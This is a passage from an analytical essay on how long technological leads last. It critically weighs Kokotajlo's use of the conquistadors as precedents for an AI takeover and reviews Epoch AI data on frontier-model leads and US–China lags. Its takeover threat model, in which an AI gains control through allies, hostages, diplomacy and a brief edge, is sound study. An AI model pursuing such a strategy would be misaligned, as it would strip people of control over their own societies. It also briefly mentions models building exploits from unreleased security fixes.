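China trained many more scientists and spent much more on research in nearly every field at once, so the 54 changes in the lead were not independent and are closer to one event than to 54. The five-year figure is therefore not a useful base rate for leads in general.

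The rankings also measure the intensity of research rather than technological leads. The Strategist explains that this intensity is a sign of where a country's technology is heading, not of its present level. For example, China ranks first in research on aircraft engines, but a researcher quoted in e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* says that Chinese engines still do not match the best American and European ones in performance, reliability or durability. The method may also favor countries with many scientists, because their scientists cite one another.

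ASPI warns of a high risk that China will gain a monopoly in 41 of the 74 fields, up from 33 a year earlier. A field gets this rating when the leading country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as the next one and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. This concentration of expertise may well make catching up harder. But rivals can read published papers too, so a field could get this rating even if the leading country has no capability that others lack.

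## The conquistadors and other chosen cases of decisive advantage

The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still could not dominate the Soviet Union, but small groups with better weapons have sometimes taken over societies thousands of times their size. The best-known examples are the conquistadors, Spanish and Portuguese adventurers who seized territory in the Americas and Asia in the early sixteenth century. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of them to argue that an AI system might take over much of the world without first having most of the world's power.

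In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo offers the conquistadors as counterexamples to what he calls a simplistic model, in which anyone who wants to take over the world needs more power than everyone else combined. On this model, a would-be conqueror must either start as a great power, such as China or the United States, or grow much faster than the rest of the world for a while. By the same reasoning, an AI in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need god-like intelligence or weapons to make up the difference.

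### Three conquests

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of the conquest | 1519–21 | 1532–72 | 1506–15 |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Epidemic | From 1520 | Before he arrived | None |
| Divisions among opponents | Subject cities resented Aztec rule | Civil war | Local rivalries |
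| Did opponents have guns? | No | No | Yes, sometimes more than he had |

Cortés had no permission to conquer anything. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of more than 200,000 people, and ruled through him. Then he marched to the coast, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. When the city rose against the Spaniards in 1520, they fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with a huge army of native allies and took the city by siege.

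Pizarro followed much the same plan in Peru. He approached the Inca emperor with a promise of peace, ambushed his retinue, took him hostage and later killed him. A puppet emperor, Manco Inca, then rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake the capital, Cuzco.

Albuquerque wanted to control trade rather than rule an empire. He planned to seize the ports that commanded the Indian Ocean so that nobody could trade there without Portugal's consent. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515.

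Kokotajlo credits these successes to better technology and better strategy and diplomacy, neither of them overwhelming. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

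In his view, the conquistadors were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for decades, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés. They also claimed to speak for a powerful king who could send more soldiers. Cortés made this claim even though the soldiers on their way had orders to arrest him.

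Kokotajlo's talk describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. A hypothetical force of 500 soldiers that grows by half after every fight would have almost 29,000 after ten fights. If it shrank by a tenth after every fight instead, it would have about 174. A modest difference in how each fight turns out can therefore decide whether a conquest succeeds, so one should expect a few spectacular successes among many failures.

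### Did he pick the winners?

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that these cases are cherry-picked. He grants that astonishing conquerors like Alexander the Great or Genghis Khan may just have been gifted or lucky. But he thinks it can't be a coincidence that three such conquerors came from the same small region within a few decades, followed by dozens of less successful ones. He adds that the conquistadors did not fail many times for each success. The two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell to them.

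He also describes how he found his third case, Albuquerque. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and went looking for one. The search took 20 minutes, and he had never heard of Albuquerque before that day.

The prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence, but it was easy to fulfil because it required only one more conqueror to have succeeded, however many had failed. Suppose there were 20 other such expeditions, each with the same independent chance of success.

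| Chance that any one expedition succeeds | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |

Albuquerque's success is good evidence that those of Cortés and Pizarro were not flukes, but it hardly helps distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 50%. To do that, Kokotajlo would have had to choose expeditions from a list without knowing how they ended and then count how many succeeded.

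He wrote the essay after reading only Wikipedia articles. When it attracted attention, he wrote down his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* before starting a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the two American conquests. Writing predictions down first makes it harder to reinterpret the facts to suit a theory, but reading more about two successful conquests can't show how often other attempts failed.

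### Disease

The most common objection to the argument is that smallpox and other European diseases defeated the Aztecs and Incas, who had no immunity. A critic of the essay argued that disease was the main cause and that weapons and cunning mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion applied "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books.

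In Mexico the order of events partly supports him. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, after he had won several battles, gained allies and taken the emperor hostage. It killed his allies as well as his enemies. But Cortés had to flee Tenochtitlan the first time he tried to hold it, before the epidemic reached the city. He conquered it only in a later siege, after smallpox had killed many of the defenders, including the new emperor.

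A few years before Pizarro arrived in Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war between two of the emperor's other sons. Kokotajlo thinks that disease mattered mainly because it caused such chaos, and that civil wars are fairly common even without disease.

He also argues that if a small force can take over a region 10,000 times its size, and disease reduces the region's strength by 90%, the force has still beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size. The critic replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its strength, because nobody knows who is in command and nobody is there to bring in the harvest. That reasoning is sound, but the first epidemics probably killed closer to half the population, and losses reached 90% only after repeated outbreaks. The Black Death killed a third to a half of the people in much of Europe, but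 a few hundred foreigners did not take over its kingdoms. Disease was probably a large help to the Spaniards, but not enough by itself.

### Whose conquest was it?

The historian Matthew Restall gives native people a much larger part in the conquest than older accounts did. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the conquistadors' Indian allies vastly outnumbered them, and the conquest was in many respects a civil war between natives.

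Kokotajlo's own figures support this. At the final siege, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so allies made up at least 98.8% of his army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Cortés's reliance on allies fits Kokotajlo's model, in which winning allies is central. But the case shows a small force gathering an army about as large as its opponent's, not a minority defeating a majority.

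The Tlaxcalans, who had been fighting the Aztecs for generations, had their own aims in the alliance and could reasonably have thought that they were using the Spaniards. The Spaniards ended up ruling them, partly because more Spaniards kept coming. Cortés began with about 500 and had about 1,000 at the siege despite heavy losses, so at least half of those at the siege must have arrived later. The Tlaxcalans were dealing with the first arrivals from a much larger society across the sea, whether or not its king had approved the expedition.

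Kokotajlo is puzzled that nobody exploited the conquistadors' quarrels, since Cortés fought other Spaniards in the middle of his campaign and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Language may partly explain this. Cortés spoke to the Aztecs mainly through Malinche, an interpreter who worked for him, so an Aztec noble had few ways to approach a discontented Spaniard. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people in Africa and Brazil sometimes played Europeans off against each other. These peoples had no central government to capture, which made a quick takeover impossible.

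### Europeans in Asia and Africa

Albuquerque is the most important of the three cases for Kokotajlo's argument, because Albuquerque had neither plague nor a large technological advantage to help him. Critics object that he conquered ports rather than civilisations. Kokotajlo replies that Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had, and that he often won against long odds, which is what matters.

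The political scientist Jason Sharman (2018) argues in *Myths of military revolution* that military innovations mattered little to European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. He says Europeans succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to states that were too strong to fight. According to a publisher's summary in Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, his later book *Empires of the Weak* argues that Europeans gained supremacy at sea "by default" because the large land powers cared little about war and trade at sea.

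China was a strong state that did care, and its fleets drove the Portuguese away from the Pearl River in 1521 and 1522. The Portuguese settled in Macau in 1557 with Chinese permission, and paid rent. According to the Times Higher Education review of *Empires of the Weak*, European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of powers like China.

Sharman probably goes too far in playing down ships and guns. In 1509, off the Indian port of Diu, a Portuguese fleet destroyed a combined fleet of Egypt and its Indian allies, who clearly did care about the sea. But Albuquerque's plan succeeded less fully than Kokotajlo suggests. The essay dates the plan's completion to 1513, yet that year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea. Spices kept reaching Egypt and Venice that way, and the trade had recovered by mid-century.

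StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* points out that western Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas in this period, while in Asia and Africa they mostly held small footholds on the coast. They had the same weapons and the same experience of intrigue everywhere, so their cunning alone can't explain the American conquests. Asians and Africans had both iron weapons and some immunity to European diseases, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two the peoples of the Americas needed more.

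### How far ahead the Spaniards were

The conquistadors' technological lead in the Americas was enormous when measured in time, though Kokotajlo calls their technology better, "but not that much better". Iron weapons had been common around the Mediterranean for more than 2,000 years, while the Aztecs fought with wooden weapons edged with volcanic glass. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had horses or ocean-going ships. A Roman legion that could cross the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages.

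Historians disagree about which weapon mattered most. In a passage quoted on the history blog Far Outliers (2012), Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main reasons for the outcome, and says failure would have been more likely if any one of them had been missing. He considers the long steel sword more decisive than the gun or the horse. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education reviewer agrees that the sword was effective but finds Restall less convincing when he disputes the superiority of the other weapons.

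In reply to critics, Kokotajlo said he meant that the advantage looked small on paper. Both sides were mostly men on foot with shields and hand weapons, and someone who knew only what each side carried would have underestimated what steel and a few horses could do. He thinks people may likewise underestimate what better drones and targeting software could do for an army. This is a useful warning about judging a lead by its description, but it doesn't make a lead of 2,000 years comparable to one of a few months or years.

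The conquistadors also had a lead in military technology that Spain did not have over its closest competitors, Portugal, France and the Ottoman Empire. Their victories in the Americas show what can happen when a leader meets a society that is very far behind, but anyone who hopes to dominate the whole world must also overcome whoever is in second place.

### The expeditions that failed

During the talk, someone asked Kokotajlo whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. He guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said that this had very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. In a written exchange with a critic, he estimated one or two failures of similar size for every success. Leaving out the failures would introduce survivorship bias. The table lists a dozen in which Europeans tried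 to seize or settle territory with forces of up to about 2,000.

| Leader and target | Years | Europeans | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojeda, coast of Colombia | 1509–10 | About 300 | Lost about 70 men in one fight and abandoned his fort |
| Nicuesa, Panama | 1509–11 | About 700 | Most died, largely from hunger and disease |
| Coutinho and Albuquerque, Calicut | 1510 | More than 1,000 | Defenders drove them back to their ships, killed Coutinho and wounded Albuquerque |
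| Albuquerque, Aden | 1513 | 1,000 or more, with Indian troops | Scaling ladders broke and the assault failed |
| Ponce de León, Florida | 1521 | About 200 | Calusa warriors drove him off, and he died of his wound |
| Ayllón, south-eastern North America | 1526 | About 600 | Survivors, perhaps 150, left within months |
| Narváez, Florida | 1528 | About 300 marched inland | Four survived |
| Montejo, Yucatán | 1527–35 | A few hundred | Withdrew twice |
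| Almagro, Chile | 1535–37 | About 500, with thousands of Andean auxiliaries | Found no riches and turned back |
| Mendoza, Río de la Plata | 1536–41 | 1,500 or more | Settlers abandoned Buenos Aires, though some founded Asunción |
| De Soto, south-eastern North America | 1539–43 | More than 600 | About half died, including de Soto |
| Coronado, south-western North America | 1540–42 | More than 300, with over 1,000 Mexican allies | Found no rich empire and returned |

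Several of these men had succeeded elsewhere. Ponce de León had conquered Puerto Rico, and Albuquerque had taken Malacca two years before he failed at Aden. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and had seen the Inca emperor captured. In North America he had the same weapons and more than three times as many soldiers as Pizarro had started with, and he also took chiefs hostage. But he found few lasting allies and no single ruler whose capture would give him control of a whole country.

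De Soto's failure suggests that success depended more on the target than on the invader's cunning and experience. An empire with one ruler, a system of tribute and resentful subjects gives an invader a central government to seize and people to recruit. The Maya had no central government, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

Kokotajlo could fairly answer that some of these expeditions never tested his claim, such as those whose men starved in a swamp rather than losing to an empire. But Calicut and Aden were rich cities whose defenders won.

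Even with the failures included, this is not a random sample. Expeditions left better records if they had a famous leader or a survivor who could write, and small slaving parties that vanished may have left none. The attempts also influenced one another. Cortés's success drew imitators who hoped to find another Mexico, but the richest and most vulnerable targets had already gone. For sampling, choosing cases because they failed is no better than choosing them because they succeeded. It would be better to trace the outcome of every licence that the Spanish crown issued to would-be conquerors. This would include most legal expeditions regardless of how they ended, though it would miss illegal ones like Cortés's.

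### Possible and likely

One example is enough to show that a small force can take over a large society. Cortés's conquest is such an example even if disease and allies helped him, because a future conqueror might have help too. His case also refutes the argument that whoever ends up in control must have started with more power than everyone else.

Showing that such takeovers are likely requires a success rate, and therefore a count of attempts. A rough list of successes from the same period would include the conquests of Puerto Rico, Cuba, Goa, Malacca, Hormuz, the Aztec empire, Guatemala, western Mexico, Peru, the Colombian highlands and central Chile, and the later conquest of northern Yucatán by Montejo's son. That makes 12 successes against the 12 failures, though how impressive the record looks depends on what one counts.

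| What counts as an attempt and a success | Record | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest of one of the two largest American empires | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Any expedition on the two lists that took lasting control of its target | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Any expedition on the two lists that brought down an empire of millions | 2 of 24 | 8% |

Kokotajlo emphasises the first row. With only two cases, a 95% Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%, and that assumes the cases were random and independent, which they were not. The second row falls within his guess of one or two failures per success, which implies a success rate of 33% to 50%. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Pizarro turned back on two voyages before the one that reached the emperor, and the defenders of Goa drove Albuquerque out once before he took the city for good. Counting these as separate attempts would lower the rate.

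Even a low success rate could leave empires in danger if many groups tried to overthrow them. If each attempt has an 8% chance of bringing down an empire and a dozen independent groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A leader deciding whether to gamble on a takeover, however, still has only an 8% chance of success.

None of these conquests meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because none gave anyone control of the world. Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for almost three centuries and still couldn't dominate its European neighbours.

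### Other chosen cases

Writers often also cite the Battle of Plassey. In 1757, Robert Clive of the English East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against perhaps 50,000. Mir Jafar, an enemy general, had secretly agreed with Clive to hold his troops back. Within eight years the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for further conquests.

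The East India Company, which won at Plassey in 1757, had already fought the Mughal Empire from 1686 to 1690, when the empire ruled most of India. The company lost, apologised and paid a fine. European weapons and drill improved between the two wars, but the larger change was the collapse of Mughal authority. Anyone who cites Plassey without the earlier defeat is choosing a moment when the target had become weak.

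Kokotajlo also mentions a case that points the other way. The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan in 1853 with steam warships, which the Japanese lacked, to force the country to trade. Japan gave way on trade but kept its independence and then modernised. Its government had followed foreign events through Dutch and Chinese traders and knew in advance that Perry was coming. Before checking, Kokotajlo correctly guessed that Japan's real ruler had avoided meeting the foreigners in person, unlike the Aztec and Inca emperors. He treats the example cautiously, since Japan's national unity and the Americans' more limited aims may have mattered more.

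Writers also tend to choose stories their readers already know. This makes their arguments easier to follow, but conquests become famous because they are extraordinary. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* says that Cortés's conquest is a useful framework for thinking about AI because it is familiar, and acknowledges that the analogy assumes a failure of alignment and several competing AIs.

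### How long the technical edge lasted

The Spanish lead in steel had lasted more than 2,000 years when Cortés landed, but only because an ocean separated Europe from the Americas. After first contact, the Spaniards' opponents could capture weapons, study them and find ways to counter them. Such a lead is useful only from first contact until the other side can fight on equal terms.

In some places, local powers acquired European weapons within a few years. The Portuguese first reached Calicut in 1498, and within five years two Italian gunfounders had deserted them and begun casting cannon for the city. Portuguese traders brought arquebuses, an early kind of musket, to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies were using them in large numbers by 1575. In Peru, Manco Inca's soldiers were using captured horses, swords and guns within about five years of Pizarro's ambush. They also learned to avoid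 open ground, where cavalry was most dangerous, and to trap Spanish columns in mountain valleys.

The Mapuche of southern Chile went furthest in overcoming the Spaniards' advantage. Their commander Lautaro had learned about horses as a servant of the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, and in 1553 his forces defeated and killed Valdivia. The Mapuche also became formidable cavalry. In a war that began in 1598, they drove the Spaniards from almost all their towns south of the Biobío river, and they stayed independent until the 1880s.

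The Incas copied the Spaniards too late. By the time Manco Inca had horses and guns, the Spaniards held Cuzco and had Andean allies. Kokotajlo argues that the period that matters is how long the victims have a realistic chance to throw the invaders out, not how long the invaders take to establish full control. In Mexico that chance lasted about two years, from the landing to the fall of Tenochtitlan. A lead doesn't have to last for generations if the leader can quickly use it to gain land, taxes and soldiers that outlast it.

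The Portuguese kept their naval edge over most Asian states for much longer, since an ocean-going warship is harder to copy than a gun. They held Hormuz for 107 years, until a Persian army with English ships took it in 1622, and Malacca for 130 years, until the Dutch and their local allies took it in 1641.

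## How long leads in AI have lasted so far

AI companies release their models on known dates and outside testers soon score them, so leads in AI are easier to date than leads in weapons or consumer goods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured these leads in *GPT-4 led in ECI far longer than any other model* (July 2026). GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, had the top score on Epoch's index of AI capability for 352 days. Through June 2026, 17 models held the top score after it, for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

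### How the index is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. Epoch AI notes that models tend to approach the maximum score on a benchmark within one to three years, after which the benchmark no longer separates good models from better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by putting more than 50 benchmarks on one scale.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the scores that models have received. Such a curve has the form

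expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 would be expected to score 12%, one at 140 would score 50% and one at 150 would score 88%. Nobody knows these values beforehand, so the method looks for the ones that best fit all the scores together. As Epoch AI explains, this works because some models have taken both easy and hard benchmarks, and their results show how much harder one is than another.

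The size of a point is arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150.

### First place by model and by firm

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* says that the lead "changed hands 17 times" after GPT-4 lost it, but many of those changes were from one OpenAI model to another. The table uses scores and release dates from Epoch AI to separate changes within a firm from changes between firms. It counts only the best new model on each date, which gives 16 successors to GPT-4 instead of 17. The last column shows how long another firm took to release a model with an equal or higher score, which is the closest measure here of a technological lead.

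| Model | Firm | Took first place | Days until any model overtook it | Days until another firm matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 34 | 72 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 38 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 | 130 |
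| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 55 | 84 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 | 161 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 | 70 |
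| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | At least 68 | At least 68 |

Among the 15 completed leads after GPT-4, the median time until any model took over was 49 days, and the median time until another firm caught up was 72 days. GPT-5.5 Pro was still first on 30 June 2026, so its lead is known only to have lasted at least 68 days. Including it raises the first median to 52 days and the second to at most 78 days.

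In half of the 16 changes, OpenAI replaced its own model. Merging those successive releases gives the time each firm stayed in first place.

| Firm | Period | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 |
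| Google | March to April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | From December 2025 | At least 201 by 30 June 2026 |

The seven completed spells after GPT-4 lasted a median of 72 days, or 78 days if the unfinished one is included. OpenAI was first on 683 of the 852 days (80%) between GPT-4 losing the lead and the end of June 2026. Anthropic and Google together had as many spells in first place as OpenAI, but most of theirs were short.

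Length-biased sampling therefore matters here too. The spell under way on a random day in that period would have lasted 164 days on average, about twice the median, even if OpenAI's last spell had ended on 30 June. OpenAI appears to usually release the next model first, but its rivals match each one within a few months.

### Small margins and revised scores

Some of these leads began or ended by a tiny margin. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by one point, although GPT-4's score could plausibly have been anywhere from 121 to 133. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro. A slightly higher score would have ended OpenAI's lead after 180 days. Epoch AI counts every increase, however small, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

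The scores also change when new benchmarks and models enter the calculation. In the data behind the table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 155.1 points and never led. In the data for a separate Epoch AI analysis, it has 156.6, which puts Google first for two weeks from 19 February 2026. That change splits OpenAI's unfinished spell of at least 201 days into a completed spell of 70 days and an unfinished one of at least 117. The median for completed spells falls only from 72 days to 70, so it is fairly reliable even though the length of any particular lead is not.

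Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer version of the index with better-founded estimates of uncertainty. Epoch AI's later figures give 90% intervals of 141 to 144 for OpenAI's o1, 143 to 147 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145 to 149 for o3. Gemini's interval overlaps both others, so it isn't certain that Google was ever ahead in spring 2025.

Who leads can also depend on the index. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 joint first.

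The Decoder suggests two explanations for the drop from a year to seven weeks. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. The first explanation fits the table better. Among the 15 completed leads after GPT-4, the first eight have a median of 48 days and the last seven a median of 49, so leads have not kept getting shorter, and the apparent decline comes from GPT-4 alone. GPT-4's own lead may have been shorter than 352 days, because OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and the data has no score for it. This would not affect OpenAI's lead as a firm.

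### New leaders in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It also ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days that month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, so Anthropic may have had only eight days before a serious challenge.

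The website Globaia uses the same Epoch data and counts 12 changes of first place between firms since GPT-4. If the first was in February 2024 and the last came with Fable 5.2, the 11 spells between them lasted 89 days on average. The seven completed spells in the table above averaged 93 days, so leads after June seem to have lasted about as long as before.

### How far behind the followers are

The three American firms are so close that none has led the others for long. A wider group of developers is further behind, including the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023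 to October 2025.

That test favors the followers because it counts a model as having caught up if the difference in scores could be due to chance. When the open-weight model had to score higher than the older leader, the lag rose to six months.

The average gap in points was 8, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. At that rate, 8 points are worth about seven months:

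8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would equal 16 months of progress. A gap can therefore grow in points without growing in time.

Nearly all of the best open-weight models in these data are Chinese, so the open-weight lag roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. The national gap can be slightly smaller because some Chinese firms keep their best models closed. In April and May 2026, three Chinese models broke the national record one after another.

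| Chinese model | Score | Released | Days after the first American model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 150.7 | 7 April 2026 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 20 April 2026 | 153 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 19 May 2026 | 182 |

The American model was Gemini 3 Pro in all three cases. These lags of five to six months were measured on the day a Chinese firm caught up. The lag is shortest then and grows until the next Chinese release. Other lags have been much shorter or longer. DeepSeek's R1 appeared 34 days after o1, the first American model to score as high, while Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came 15 months after GPT-4.

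The estimated lag on a particular skill can differ from the lag on the general index, but one estimate for cyber tasks is close to it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on these tasks.

A follower can also do a lot before it catches up with the leader. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Finding unknown flaws is probably harder, but a state that wanted to harm or deter a leader might manage with attacks built from security fixes.

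### Unreleased models, ceilings and copying

The index dates leads by public release, but a company can use a model internally before then. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three days after it released o1, but did not release o3 until 16 April 2025. If the December version was as good as the released one, Google did not take the lead in March 2025. OpenAI's two long spells and Google's 22 days between them would then form a single OpenAI lead of 432 days. The median for completed spells would still be 72 days, but the length of the longest lead after GPT-4 would double.

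Epoch AI adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appears in Epoch's data without a score. Some of the strongest models are available only to selected customers. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass a check can use it.

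Benchmarks can also hide a lead when they become too easy. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 140, a model at 170 would score 99.8% and one at 180 would score 99.97%. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-5 and a model at 140, but a few faulty questions would be enough to hide it. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that designers have to trade precision against range. A benchmark can detect small differences within a narrow range if its questions are about equally hard, but widening the range leaves fewer questions at each level and makes the results noisier. Combining many benchmarks helps only while some of them are still hard for the best models.

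The followers' scores may be too high as well. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers work harder to raise scores on public ones. That would make the true lag longer than four to six months.

Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek openly used outputs from its own R1 to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and a rival with access to a leader's product could do something similar. Such copying shortens the measured lag, but rivals couldn't do it with a model the leader kept secret. Lags measured between public models could therefore understate how long a secret lead would last.

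### Leads in chips and customers

Leads in the resources behind AI seem to be larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power from AI chips delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that newly added AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that pace, it would reach the present American total after

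log₂(72 / 10) × 9 = 26 months

This rough calculation puts the United States about two years ahead in chips, compared with about half a year in models. It assumes that China can get chips as fast as the rest of the world, which is doubtful. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, and trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

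A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power can apparently build models that are only months behind. It may be at a greater disadvantage in running them, because the number of copies that can work at once depends on the number of chips. A comparison of each side's best model would not show that difference.

An advantage in cost can also outlast a lead in scores. When GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, it cost about 40% as much per task, so OpenAI was well ahead on cost. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. To keep its customers, a company therefore has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better connections to the software they already use, which make switching harder.

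### Beside the business figures

The median of 72 days until another firm catches up is far shorter than the three years or so that imitators of civilian products typically needed, but the two figures measure different events. The three years run from the first sale of a new kind of product to the arrival of a competitor. Most models in the table are improved versions of an existing product, and several firms were already selling something similar.

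The Yale survey of research managers is a closer comparison. In two-thirds of industries, managers expected rivals to duplicate a typical unpatented product within a year. AI models belong in that fastest group, but the survey doesn't show how much of the year rivals in other industries needed. Time in first place on the index isn't equivalent to time as market leader, because a model loses first place as soon as another scores a fraction of a point higher.

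The index provides some data on how common leads of 0.3 to 3 years are, which Kokotajlo thought could be decisive. Of the 16 completed leads over other firms in the table, including GPT-4's, three (19%) lasted at least 0.3 years, or 110 days. These were the leads of GPT-4, o1-mini and o3-pro, and the longest was just under one year. This rate is for publicly released models, and the o3 case suggests that it could be higher for the models companies have in their laboratories.

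## Whether an AI lead could escape the historical pattern

Since GPT-4, rivals have typically matched the best AI model within about ten weeks, a very short lead by the standards of other technologies. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that even a short lead could be decisive if AI improves fast enough while it lasts.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond any human.

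1. The nearest competitor in a technology race is usually between a few months and a few years behind.
2. The takeoff may take less time than that.
3. If it does, the first project will finish its takeoff before the second one starts.
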